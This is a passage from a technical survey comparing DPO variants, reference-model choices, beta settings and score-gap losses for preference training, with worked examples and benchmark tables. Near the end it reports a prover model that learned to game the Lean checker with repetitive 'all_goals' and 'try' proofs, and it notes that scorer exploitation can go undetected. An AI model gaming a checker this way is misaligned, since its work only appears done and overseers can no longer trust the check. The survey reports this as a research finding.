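| Off-RL | 46.3 | 47.4 | 29.7 |
| FPA | 51.8 | 49.4 | 30.9 |

Plain DPO beat both versions modified to protect the preferred outputs on two of the three models, so this protection does not reliably improve accuracy. FPA did best on all three. Penalising incorrect solutions less does not by itself explain FPA's advantage, since halving the penalty on all of them lowered Off-RL's score on Qwen3 from 46.3 to 45.1. FPA modifies Off-RL, not DPO, so the table doesn't show whether the same adjustment would help DPO.

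### Choosing different pairs, or different tokens

Filtering changes the training data but not the loss. When a model writes many programs per problem, a team could pair each correct program with the incorrect one that gives the lowest CHES score. This would keep the problem in the training set, whereas discarding similar pairs might remove it. But near-identical pairs show most precisely what makes a program wrong, so filtering may remove useful training examples. Razin and colleagues tested their filter only on refusals and left open whether it helps on other tasks.

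Another option is to keep the pair and train on only part of it. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) masks the opening tokens that two reasoning attempts share. This doesn't change the standard DPO loss, where those tokens already cancel, but it can matter if the loss also has a likelihood term. *QiMeng-SALV* (2025) trains on Verilog, a language for describing circuits. It compares the code behind each output signal and computes the loss only on the parts where one program is right and the other wrong. Function-level labels serve a similar purpose in ordinary programs.

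Deng and colleagues apply the idea to single tokens in GRPO. They use hidden embeddings to find the tokens in wrong answers whose penalties most lower the likelihood of correct answers, and they reduce those penalties. Many of these tokens belong to key reasoning steps that the correct answers also contain. This method improved mathematics results on models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. It also kept the benefit of learning from wrong answers, which was lost when the team removed the penalties entirely.

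## The reference model: how tightly it binds and which model to use

The same preference pair can produce a strong update with one reference model and almost none with another. To see why, let $a$ be the policy's log-probability of the preferred output minus that of the dispreferred one, and let $b$ be the same difference for the reference model. The reward margin is then

$$m=\beta\,(a-b)$$

Usually the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so $a=b$ and every pair starts with a margin of 0 and a gradient weight of 0.5. With any other reference, the starting margins differ from pair to pair. Suppose beta is 0.1 and the policy slightly favours the worse output of a pair, with $a=-2$:

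| Reference model | $b$ | Starting margin | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the policy | −2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Strongly favours the better output | 6 | −0.8 | 0.69 |
| Strongly favours the worse output | −10 | 0.8 | 0.31 |

Training gives a pair more weight when the reference model agrees with its label. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the reference as adjusting the weight of each pair. Beta controls how much the reference affects this weight. With a beta of 1, the last two margins would be −8 and 8, and training would almost ignore the pair in the last row.

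The reference model is also meant to keep the policy near a known distribution. The objective behind DPO does this with a KL penalty. The loss has no separate penalty term, but its gradient shrinks as the policy moves away from the reference. When $a$ exceeds $b$ by $5/\beta$, the gradient's weight is down to 0.007. That gap is 50 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 500 when it is 0.01. With a deterministic check, the margin has no finite target, so this shrinking gradient is the only restraint that $\beta$ provides. The restraint depends only on the difference between $a$ and $b$, so both outputs can still become less likely.

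Most of the evidence on these choices comes from chat data. In the main experiments below, a language model or reward model usually ranked the responses, and another language model judged the results.

### A smaller beta helps until the model breaks

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two chat models on about 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored four responses to each request, from different models. In each pair, the preferred output was the highest-scoring response, and the dispreferred output was chosen at random from the other three.

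The first model, mistral-7b, is Mistral 7B after SFT on conversations. The second, tulu-2-7b, is Llama 2 7B after SFT on a mixture of instructions. In each run, the reference was a frozen copy of the starting model. The table shows scores on AlpacaEval 2, a set of about 800 requests. GPT-4 judges the comparisons, and the score is the percentage that a model wins against GPT-4, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers. The table also shows ranking accuracy on held-out pairs, in per cent.

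| Beta | mistral-7b, score | mistral-7b, ranking accuracy | tulu-2-7b, score | tulu-2-7b, ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5 | 8.50 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5 | 9.38 | 46.2 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3 | 9.96 | 48.3 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4 | 10.46 | 53.6 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5 | 7.86 | 60.5 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4 | degenerate | 68.0 |

The best beta was five to ten times smaller than 0.1, the value two well-known earlier projects had used for these models. But the safe range was narrow. Halving beta from its best value lowered mistral-7b's score by almost four points and put tulu-2-7b's score below where it was before DPO. Halving it again made tulu-2-7b's output unusable.

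Smaller differences in the table mean little, because these are single runs and another team reports a standard deviation of about 0.8 points on this benchmark. A third model, with 1.5 billion parameters, also did best at 0.02, but its scores varied irregularly between 4.75 and 5.89 before it degenerated at 0.001.

Ranking accuracy kept rising as the models got worse, so it can't be used to choose beta. Reward accuracy is no better a guide, since it was highest for mistral-7b at a beta of 0.005. A team with an automatic check can choose beta more directly by training with several values and comparing pass rates on held-out problems.

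Liu and colleagues examined individual tokens to find the cause of the breakdown. With a small beta, most tokens changed little in probability, but a few changed enormously. A drop of 10 in log-probability makes a token about 22,000 times less likely. Among frequent tokens, the end-of-response marker fell the most, and it fell further as beta shrank, so the responses grew longer. The loss depends on a sum over all the tokens in an output, so it can't stop a few of them from changing this much.

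The best value of beta also depends on the data. In translation experiments by Chen, Yang and colleagues, a beta of 0.1 was too small. Pan and colleagues searched values from 0.005 to 1 on four chat models, and the best for plain DPO ranged from 0.005 to 0.05. The two models that had been through only basic SFT did best with the smallest value. This makes sense if a weak starting model has to move further to improve.

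### A stronger model as the reference

The usual reference is the model that training is supposed to improve, so holding the policy close to it may limit the result. Liu and colleagues tried two stronger references, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and Llama 3 70B Instruct. The table gives the best AlpacaEval 2 score across the beta values they tried, with each model's own score in brackets.

| Model in training | Own copy as reference | Mistral Instruct (20.55) | Llama 3 70B (34.40) |
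|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-7b (7.57) | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| tulu-2-7b (8.50) | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Using Mistral Instruct as the reference raised mistral-7b's score by four points but left tulu-2-7b worse than before training. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference must resemble the model being trained. Mistral Instruct shares a base model with mistral-7b, and Llama 3 belongs to the same family as Llama 2, the base model for tulu-2-7b.

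The evidence for this explanation is weak. Llama 3 raised tulu-2-7b's score by only 0.7 points, which could be noise, and the two models divide text into tokens differently. The explanation therefore rests mainly on the two results with Mistral Instruct. Still, an unrelated reference could plausibly cause trouble, because unrelated models can assign different probabilities to a pair for reasons other than quality, such as differences in phrasing. Those differences affect the starting margins, and a larger beta magnifies them.

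Did mistral-7b learn more from the pairs with the better reference, or did the reference simply pull it towards its own behaviour? The trained model scored 20.25, just below the reference's 20.55. The scores at other values of beta also suggest a pull:

| Beta | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-7b with Mistral Instruct as reference | 18.74 | 20.25 | 19.58 | 17.18 | 15.34 |

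At a beta of 10, the gradient is almost zero once $a$ exceeds $b$ by 0.5. Training can therefore do little more than raise the policy's preference on each pair to match the reference's, but this alone scored higher than ordinary DPO's best result. As beta fell and the reference had less influence, the score dropped towards that of ordinary DPO.

The Llama 3 result shows that such a pull doesn't always occur. Llama 3 itself scored 34.40, yet mistral-7b scored slightly lower with Llama 3 as the reference than with a copy of itself. This may be because the reference affects training only through one number per pair, $b$, which carries far less information than its full predictions for every token would.

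A pull towards Mistral Instruct's responses probably explains most of the four extra points, but the experiment can't settle this without a comparison with ordinary imitation of those responses. A practical objection is that anyone who has a stronger model of the same size could train that model instead, with its own copy as the reference.

### References that move during training

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, update the reference as the policy improves. Their method, TR-DPO, has two versions. The soft update mixes the policy's weights into the reference's at every training step:

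$$\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}$$

The hard update copies the policy's parameters into the reference once every $\tau$ steps. Right after each copy, every pair again has a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5, so pairs that had almost stopped affecting the policy's training start to affect it again.

DPO's gradient fades during training, and Gorbatovski and colleagues explain why this creates a need to update the reference model. If both outputs of a pair have lost probability to outputs outside the data, a faded gradient can do little to reverse this, and resetting the reference model gives training another chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead attributes the need for updates to a KL penalty that grows until it dominates the loss, but DPO's loss has no such term.

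They tested the idea on two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained with SFT on conversations and the other the official Instruct model. The table shows scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder requests.

| Training | SFT model, AlpacaEval 2 | SFT model, Arena-Hard | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 15.9 | 40.3 | 32.6 |
| TR-DPO, soft ($\alpha=0.8$) | 27.3 | 21.3 | 43.5 | 34.7 |
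| TR-DPO, hard ($\tau=32$) | 27.7 | 20.2 | 42.8 | 32.4 |

Moving the reference helped the weaker model a lot. The gains on the Instruct model were much smaller, and on Arena-Hard they were within the margin of error. However, the DPO scores come from another team's paper with a similar set-up, so other training details may explain some of the difference.

The best update interval varied widely between models. On the Llama SFT model, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 27.7 with a copy every 32 steps to 20.3 with one every 256. Pythia 2.8B, an older model trained on dialogues, did better with less frequent copies. It won 30% of comparisons against plain DPO and lost 51% with a copy every 64 steps, but won 43% and lost 35% with one every 1,024. That run had only about 1,250 steps, so the better setting reset the reference model only once. Training became unstable with $\alpha$ at 0.9 or with copies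 more often than every 16 steps.

The soft-update results are hard to reconcile with the stated rule. If the weights move at a steady rate, the reference trails the policy by $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ steps, or nine steps when $\alpha$ is 0.1. Copying every 16 steps gives an average lag of about eight, so the two settings should behave similarly, but they scored 17.2 and 26.4. This may be because the soft updates ran less often than once per step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a version that mixes the weights only once every set number of steps.

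Updating the reference frequently also removes most of the restraint, because beta then limits how far the policy moves in each interval but not in total. Suppose beta is 0.1 and $a$ rises by 20 each interval, which brings the margin to 2 before the policy is copied into the reference and the margin resets. After ten intervals, $a$ has risen by 200. With a fixed reference, the gradient would have vanished long before $a$ rose that far.

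This extra distance doesn't seem to explain all of the gain. Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared Pythia models trained with a beta of 0.03 for TR-DPO and 0.01 for DPO, so that both had moved equally far from the SFT model. GPT-4 rated the TR-DPO model's answers higher, and both the preferred and the dispreferred outputs kept more of their probability. This supports their view that less probability had moved to outputs outside the pairs, though the evidence comes from one small model.

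### Errors carried from round to round

Methods that train in rounds usually make the latest policy the new reference. Iterative RPO did this on mathematics and also collected new samples. A mistake from one round can then become part of the starting point for the next.

Suppose a wrong label in round 1 lowers $a$ by 10 for some pair, and round 2 has the correct label. With the round 1 model as the reference, the pair starts round 2 with a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5, just as it would if the round 1 label had been correct. With the original model as the reference and a beta of 0.1, it would start with a margin of −1 and a weight of 0.73, so training would correct the mistake faster. The drawback of a fixed reference is that if round 1 had correctly raised $a$ by 10, the pair would start round 2 with a weight of only 0.27.

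Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, look for a compromise by merging the models from all the rounds so far into one reference. The merged model's weights are

$$\theta^*=\sum_t\alpha_t\,\theta^{(t)}$$

where the shares $\alpha_t$ are positive and add up to one. A short training run chooses the shares so that the merged model favours the preferred outputs, while a bonus for evenly spread shares keeps any one model from taking over. Without that bonus, the shares collapsed onto a single model, and the final result was about five points worse.

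Fu and Xue trained Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds on requests for help. After each round, the model wrote new responses and a reward model ranked them. To imitate labelling errors, they swapped the two outputs in a randomly chosen share of the pairs. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which a small GPT model preferred the trained model's response to the SFT model's.

| Labels swapped | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 | DPO, round 3 | Merged reference, round 3 |
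|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

With no labels swapped, ordinary DPO improved in every round, so replacing the reference did no visible harm. With 10% or 30% swapped, the third round undid some of the progress. The merged reference prevented this. Its gain over ordinary DPO was largest with 10% swapped and was still seven points with none swapped, so it must do more than limit the spread of labelling errors.

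These results may not carry over to automatic checks, because the mistakes these checks make are rarely random. A test suite that doesn't include an empty list will pass the same kind of faulty program in every round. All the earlier models will have learned from that mistake, so merging them can't average it out. A verifier model whose verdicts vary between runs makes errors more like those in this experiment.

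### A reference that has already learned from the pairs

Pan and colleagues' method, Pre-DPO, first runs ordinary DPO. It then restarts from the original model and trains on the same pairs, using the model from the first run as the reference.

This changes which pairs have the most influence at the start. Suppose the original model has no preference between the two outputs in either of two pairs, so $a$ is 0 for both. The first run raised the difference to 10 for one pair but lowered it to −5 for the other, because of training on the rest of the data. With a beta of 0.1, their starting weights in the second run are 0.73 and 0.38. The second run therefore initially gives more weight to pairs that the model learned in the first run.

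| Model | DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | Pre-DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | DPO, Arena-Hard | Pre-DPO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B after SFT | 10.5 | 12.5 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B after SFT | 24.8 | 27.4 | 33.1 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 62.9 | 68.8 |

Unlike mistral-7b with Mistral Instruct as its reference, these models mostly ended up better than their reference, so a pull towards the reference can't explain the whole gain. More training can't explain it either, because two passes of ordinary DPO over the data gave 11.0 and 35.2 on the two Llama models, compared with 12.5 and 39.3 for Pre-DPO.

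Liu and colleagues had earlier tried the same procedure on mistral-7b, with less encouraging results. They used the DPO model that scored 16.24 as the reference for a second run, starting again from the original model. The best score was 16.75, a gain well within the noise. The best beta rose from 0.01 to 1, as it generally does with stronger references. Pan and colleagues also needed a larger beta on three of their four models.

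Pan and colleagues tested whether the reference needs to be trained on the same pairs as the policy by splitting the data in half and training Qwen2.5 3B on each half. On the first half, plain DPO scored 11.6. Pre-DPO scored 13.9 with a reference trained on that half and 12.9 with one trained on the other. On the second half, all three scores were between 13.8 and 14.1. Training the reference on the same pairs may help a little, but this test is too small to confirm it.

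Giving more weight to pairs that are easy to learn makes sense when many labels are wrong. It is less clearly useful when a compiler or a good test suite assigned the labels. A pair the first run failed to learn may then be a hard problem with a correct label, and Pre-DPO would train on it less.

### Training without a reference

Removing the reference from the loss amounts to replacing it with a model that gives every output the same probability, because $b$ is then always 0. Liu and colleagues tested this on mistral-7b without changing anything else in the loss. The best score was 12.84, compared with 16.25 for DPO with the usual reference, and the responses averaged 745 tokens instead of 359. With a reference that gives the probability of a response without the request as input, the score was 13.63. Both alternatives improved on the untrained model's 7.57.

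The version without a reference model needed a beta of 100. At that setting, a pair stops contributing to training once the preferred output is even slightly more likely than the dispreferred one, so it acts as early stopping for each pair.

#### SimPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replace the reference with two other devices. Let $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ be the policy's average log-probability per token for the preferred and dispreferred outputs. The loss is

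$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\ell_w-\beta\ell_l-\gamma\big)$$

Averaging over the tokens keeps outputs from scoring higher just because they are short. The constant $\gamma$ is the target margin by which $\beta\ell_w$ should exceed $\beta\ell_l$. The gradient weight stays above 0.5 until the difference reaches $\gamma$.

Suppose the preferred output has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −80, while the dispreferred one has 200 tokens and a log-probability of −140. The preferred output is far more likely in total, but its average log-probability per token is lower, at −0.8 against −0.7. With a beta of 2 and a $\gamma$ of 1, the expression in brackets is −1.2 and the gradient weight is 0.77. DPO with a copy of the policy as its reference would give this pair a starting weight of 0.5, like every other pair.

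SimPO's beta multiplies an average per token instead of a total, so its values of 2 to 2.5 are numerically much larger than DPO's. For a 200-token output, a beta of 2 multiplies the total log-probability by 0.01, about the same as the best DPO settings for mistral-7b.

Length normalisation was essential to SimPO. On a Mistral model after SFT, SimPO scored 21.5 on AlpacaEval 2 with normalisation and 11.9 without it, compared with 15.1 for DPO. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 instead lowered SimPO's score to 16.8. The model trained without normalisation wrote long, repetitive text, much as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

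SimPO's loss does not penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. Meng and colleagues found that their models stayed fairly close to it anyway. They attribute this to a low learning rate, varied data and the general robustness of language models, but warn that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its output badly deteriorates.

SimPO ran about 20% faster than a standard DPO implementation and used 10% less memory. Most of that advantage disappears if engineers compute the reference model's log-probabilities in advance. TR-DPO can't use this shortcut because its reference keeps changing, but it took only 3% to 4% longer than a standard DPO run.

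#### ORPO

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, remove both the reference and the separate SFT stage. They train on the preferred outputs by SFT and add a small penalty that contrasts them with the dispreferred ones. Let $P$ be the exponential of an output's average log-probability per token. The loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{P_w/(1-P_w)}{P_l/(1-P_l)}\right)$$

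If the average log-probabilities are −0.5 for the preferred output and −0.7 for the dispreferred one, the SFT term is 0.5 and the contrast term is also about 0.5. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the contrast adds only 0.05 to the loss. ORPO therefore mostly trains the policy to imitate the preferred outputs. This keeps the policy close to those outputs and so partly serves the purpose of a reference model.

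In the original experiments, ORPO beat DPO easily. Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) won 71.8% of comparisons on the first version of AlpacaEval after ORPO, and 50.6% after SFT and DPO. But DPO was probably badly tuned, because it added only 2.2 points to the 48.4% Phi-2 had reached with SFT alone, and Llama 2 7B produced unusable text after the same SFT and DPO recipe.

DPO's performance on the Mistral SFT model depends heavily on beta. Liu and colleagues reached 16.25 on AlpacaEval 2 by lowering beta to 0.01, compared with 13.4 for an existing DPO model trained with a beta of 0.1 and 14.7 for ORPO.

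#### How they compare

Meng and colleagues tuned each method separately on four models. The table shows their AlpacaEval 2 scores.

| Training | Mistral 7B after SFT | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B after SFT | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

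SimPO did best on all four. It also changed how the loss treats length, so its lead doesn't show that reference models are useless. On the Llama SFT model, TR-DPO later scored more than five points higher than SimPO.

SimPO's advantage may also be smaller when a model learns from its own samples, as is common with automatic checks. Pan and colleagues found that SimPO beat DPO by 2.6 and 9.9 points on their two SFT models, which learned from other models' responses. DPO was ahead by 2.5 and 0.5 points on the two Instruct models, which learned from their own. They suggest that length normalisation had less to correct in the Instruct models' pairs, where the two responses differed in length by 30% and 22% on average, compared with 47% for the SFT models.

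The two approaches can also be combined. When Pan and colleagues used models trained with SimPO as the references for Pre-DPO, AlpacaEval 2 scores rose above SimPO's on all four models, by 1.2 to 5.0 points.

### What is known for tests, answers and proofs

A non-exhaustive search found no experiments that varied only the reference model on pairs ranked by tests, answers or proofs. Several studies come close. Lanchantin and colleagues changed the reference in their mathematics runs but refreshed the samples at the same time. *Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) used a related method on mathematics problems, with the first round's model as the reference for the second. Two models improved further in the second round, but this doesn't isolate the effect of the new reference.

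Some of the chat studies also tested their models on mathematics, where a program can check the answers. These tests measure side effects, because the training pairs were still chat responses. Meng and colleagues report these GSM8K scores for the same models as above:

| Training | Mistral 7B after SFT | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B after SFT | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 28.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 68.7 |
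| DPO | 21.8 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 49.8 |
| ORPO | 42.2 | 36.9 | 50.0 | 64.6 |
| SimPO | 22.2 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 50.7 |

SimPO was the best method for chat but lowered the mathematics score of every model. ORPO raised two of the scores, which Meng and colleagues attribute to its SFT term. That fits the experiments in which a likelihood term protected correct solutions. DPO's scores also fell, though one drop was negligible, so the reference model didn't provide the same protection.

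Updating the reference model during training didn't help on mathematics either. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared DPO with both versions of TR-DPO on GSM8K and MATH questions, using the two Llama 3 models. Plain DPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. But the scores were erratic. With IPO, a related loss, adding soft updates on the SFT model raised the GSM8K score by 19 points and lowered the MATH score by 17.

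The two papers also report opposite effects for plain DPO. On Llama 3 8B after SFT, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that it raised the GSM8K score from 55.2 to 78.0, while Meng and colleagues found that nearly the same training lowered it from 46.3 to 38.7. The tests presented the questions differently, and Meng and colleagues mention a mismatched prompt format as a possible cause of the drops. Chat training may therefore have changed how well the models handled each format as well as how well they could calculate.

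The findings about mismatched references may matter for code. If log-ratios are unreliable on text that the reference would rarely write, as STEP-KTODER hypothesises, training on programs from another model could cause problems even when the reference is an exact copy of the policy. The margins would all start at zero, so the problems would appear only as training proceeds.

*MDPO* (2025), designed for multi-step mathematical reasoning, builds on SimPO's loss and also needs no reference model. Such methods have no term that ties the policy to its starting point, so they rely more on the learning rate and on stopping training in time.

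The usual reference model doesn't prevent the trained model from exploiting a check. *Goedel-Prover* (2025) applied DPO to Lean proofs, using about 30,000 problems that its model had solved in one to four of 16 attempts. For each problem, the paper paired a random correct proof with a random failed one. After training, the model began to repeat two general-purpose commands, `all_goals`, which applies a tactic to every open goal, and `try`, which ignores a tactic's failure. Lean accepts such proofs if they are correct, however long and clumsy they are. In response, the team chose the shortest correct proof as the preferred output and kept the other DPO settings the same.

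## How the size of the score gap affects learning

Suppose a program that passes all ten of its tests could be paired with any of three others. The first fails one test, the second fails all ten, and the third does not compile. Plain DPO treats the three pairs alike because it uses only the order of the scores.

A larger score gap can mean that the preferred output is better by a wider margin, or that the preference label is more likely to be correct. If a model wrote the tests, one wrong test can reverse a result of ten against nine, but reversing ten against zero would take several. With trusted tests, a larger gap doesn't make the label more reliable, because a program that fails even one test is certainly wrong. The number of tests passed is also only a rough measure of quality. If nine tests are easy and one is hard, a program can pass the nine easy tests without handling the main difficulty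 of the problem.

### IPO: the same finite target for every pair

When one output always beats another, DPO's ideal difference in rewards between them is infinite. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that beta then has no effect on the final policy. The formula for the optimal policy divides the difference in rewards by beta, and infinity divided by any beta is still infinity, so the losing output ends up with a probability of zero.

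The same thing can happen when a noisy verifier judges each pair only once, because DPO treats an output that won once as if it would always win.

The cause is that DPO in effect maximises the log-odds of winning, $\log(q/(1-q))$, where $q$ is the chance of winning. On this scale, going from 99% to 99.9% is worth as much as going from 50% to 91%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues maximise $q$ itself instead, which can't exceed 1. They call the method identity preference optimisation (IPO). In terms of the reward margin $m$, its loss is

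$$\left(\frac{m}{\beta}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

This loss is zero when the margin is exactly 0.5. With a beta of 0.1, the odds between the two outputs then differ from the reference model's by a factor of $e^5$, about 148. If the margin rises above 0.5, the loss increases and training reduces the margin.

Suppose there are only two possible outputs, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and the first always wins. DPO pushes the first output's probability towards 100% at any beta. IPO raises it to 99.3% at a beta of 0.1, 62% at a beta of 1 and 51% at a beta of 10, so beta again controls how far the policy moves.

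Chen, Malladi and colleagues point out that IPO adds a fixed amount to the reference model's preference, which may be too little to correct the order when the reference model strongly favours the worse output. If the reference model gives the preferred output a log-probability 10 lower than the dispreferred one, IPO with a beta of 0.1 aims to reduce that gap by 5. The loss would then be zero even though the policy was still about 150 times as likely to write the worse output. IPO also allows both outputs to become less likely. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that it controls the ratio between the two probabilities but not how far each one moves from the reference.

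The 2024 paper tested IPO only on toy problems with up to four possible outputs. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) compared it with DPO in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, using MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. They paired correct answers with incorrect ones, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 46.6% after DPO and 47.2% after IPO. IPO got only about 14 more questions right than DPO, so the finite target made little difference here.

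IPO doesn't use the score gap either. Ten tests against nine and ten against zero both have a target of 0.5.

### ODPO: requiring more when the gap is larger

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract an offset $\Delta$ from the margin before computing the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma(m-\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\alpha\log G$$

Here $G$ is the score gap, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the offset. In this method, called ODPO, $\alpha$ is usually 1, which simplifies the loss to $\log(1+G\,e^{-m})$.

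To apply this to the three pairs, a team has to choose a score for programs that don't compile. Suppose it gives them −5, and gives other programs 1 point for each test passed. The table shows the ODPO loss and gradient weight for each pair at a margin of 0.5. Plain DPO would give all three a loss of 0.47 and a weight of 0.38.

| Pair | Score gap | Offset | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
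| 10 tests against 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 10 tests against 0 | 10 | 2.30 | 1.96 | 0.86 |
| 10 tests against a compile error | 15 | 2.71 | 2.31 | 0.90 |

The logarithm limits the effect of the arbitrary −5. Changing it to −10 would raise the last weight only from 0.90 to 0.92. But the units of the score matter, which they don't in plain DPO. If the score is the fraction of tests passed, the first gap is 0.1 and its offset is −2.30. The loss and weight for that pair both drop to 0.06, so it has almost no effect on training. The pair with a gap of ten tests now has an offset of 0, as in plain DPO.

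Negative offsets help explain the original results. In one experiment, Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using a classifier to score them. The scores ran from 0 to 2, so no offset could exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69. Two reviews with the same predicted sentiment differed in score by at most 0.5, so their offset was always negative. ODPO therefore changed the training mostly by giving less weight to pairs of about equally good reviews.

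In the sentiment experiment, the team trained models with 14 values of beta and looked for results that no other run beat on both positive sentiment and closeness to the starting model. ODPO produced all of these results with 5,000 pairs, 66% with 7,500 and 100% with 10,000. In a similar experiment on reducing toxic text, ODPO cut toxicity by almost half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO barely changed it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO nearly caught up.

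The results on summaries were weaker. People had scored the training summaries on a seven-point scale, and GPT-4 compared the trained models' summaries of 100 posts. ODPO won 54% of comparisons with DPO on average, ranging from 48% to 62% depending on the sampling temperature. All the models in these experiments were small and already old in 2024.

Using the raw gap as the offset, instead of its logarithm, also beat DPO on film reviews. But these models had to move more than twice as far from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, to reach the same level of positive sentiment.

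### Matching the margin to the gap

With an offset, a pair loses its influence later, but the loss still keeps falling however large the margin grows. Reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), which Nvidia proposed in 2024 in its work on Nemotron-4 340B, instead trains the model to make the margin equal to the score gap times a constant $\eta$.

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of measuring the distance between the margin and its target. One is the squared difference. The other turns the target into a win probability, $g=\sigma(\eta G)$. Up to a constant, the loss is then the average DPO loss from the first section, $-g\log\sigma(m)-(1-g)\log\sigma(-m)$, so a larger score gap has the same effect as a more reliable win.

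The gradient weight is now $g-\sigma(m)$. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.5 per test and both of the first two pairs have reached a margin of 0.5. The pair with ten tests against nine has a target margin of 0.5, so its weight is 0 and it contributes no gradient. The pair with ten against zero has a target of 5 and a weight of 0.37, almost the same as under DPO. If training on other pairs raised the first pair's margin to 2, its weight would become −0.26 and its gradient would push the margin back towards 0.5.

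Several other methods are special cases of RPO. DPO corresponds to an infinite score gap for every pair, and IPO to the squared difference with a constant target of 0.5. When scores are trustworthy, RPO also fits the theory behind DPO better than plain DPO does. For example, if a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0 and $\eta$ is 1, the target margin is 1. The optimal policy has this same margin, which plain DPO overshoots on such pairs.

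RPO can also compare more than two outputs at once. It turns their scores into target probabilities, does the same with their implicit rewards, and trains the model to bring the second set of probabilities closer to the targets. For programs that pass ten, nine and zero tests, with $\eta$ at 0.5, the target probabilities are 0.62, 0.38 and 0.004. All three start at 0.33, so training pushes the first two programs up and the last one down. Plain DPO on the first two programs would push down the one that passes nine tests, although that program is nearly right.

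Sun and colleagues used the same reward model to score the training outputs and to evaluate the trained models, so that they could compare methods cleanly. This resembles training against an automatic metric. They report that RPO with freshly sampled outputs beat existing methods. Their set-up measures how well a method raises a given score, so it would not show whether a model had learned to exploit the scorer.

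### DPO with ratings

Two newer methods combine the order of the outputs with a rating gap. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, call them RDPO and ML-RDPO. Their losses are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{RDPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(m-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}G\Big),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{ML-RDPO}}=-\log\sigma(m)+\frac{(G-m)^2}{2V}$$

RDPO has the same form as ODPO with the raw gap as its offset. A smaller setting of $\beta_1$ means more trust in the ratings. ML-RDPO adds a second term to the DPO loss that pulls the margin towards the gap $G$. $V$ is the assumed variance of the errors in the rating gaps. With $V$ at 0.01, the value used in the experiments, the second term dominates and the margin settles almost exactly at $G$.

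#### What the guarantees cover

The guarantees concern how far the trained policy falls short of the best one, measured by expected reward minus the KL penalty. For RDPO, the bound on the shortfall is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{E_{\text{DPO}},\,E_{\text{rating}}\}}$$

$E_{\text{rating}}$ is the average squared error of the rating gaps. $E_{\text{DPO}}$ is the corresponding error for DPO and shrinks as the number of pairs grows. Accurate ratings give a better bound than DPO, and poor ratings give the same bound as DPO. This holds only if $\beta_1 = \beta E_{\text{rating}}/E_{\text{DPO}}$, and in practice nobody knows either error exactly.

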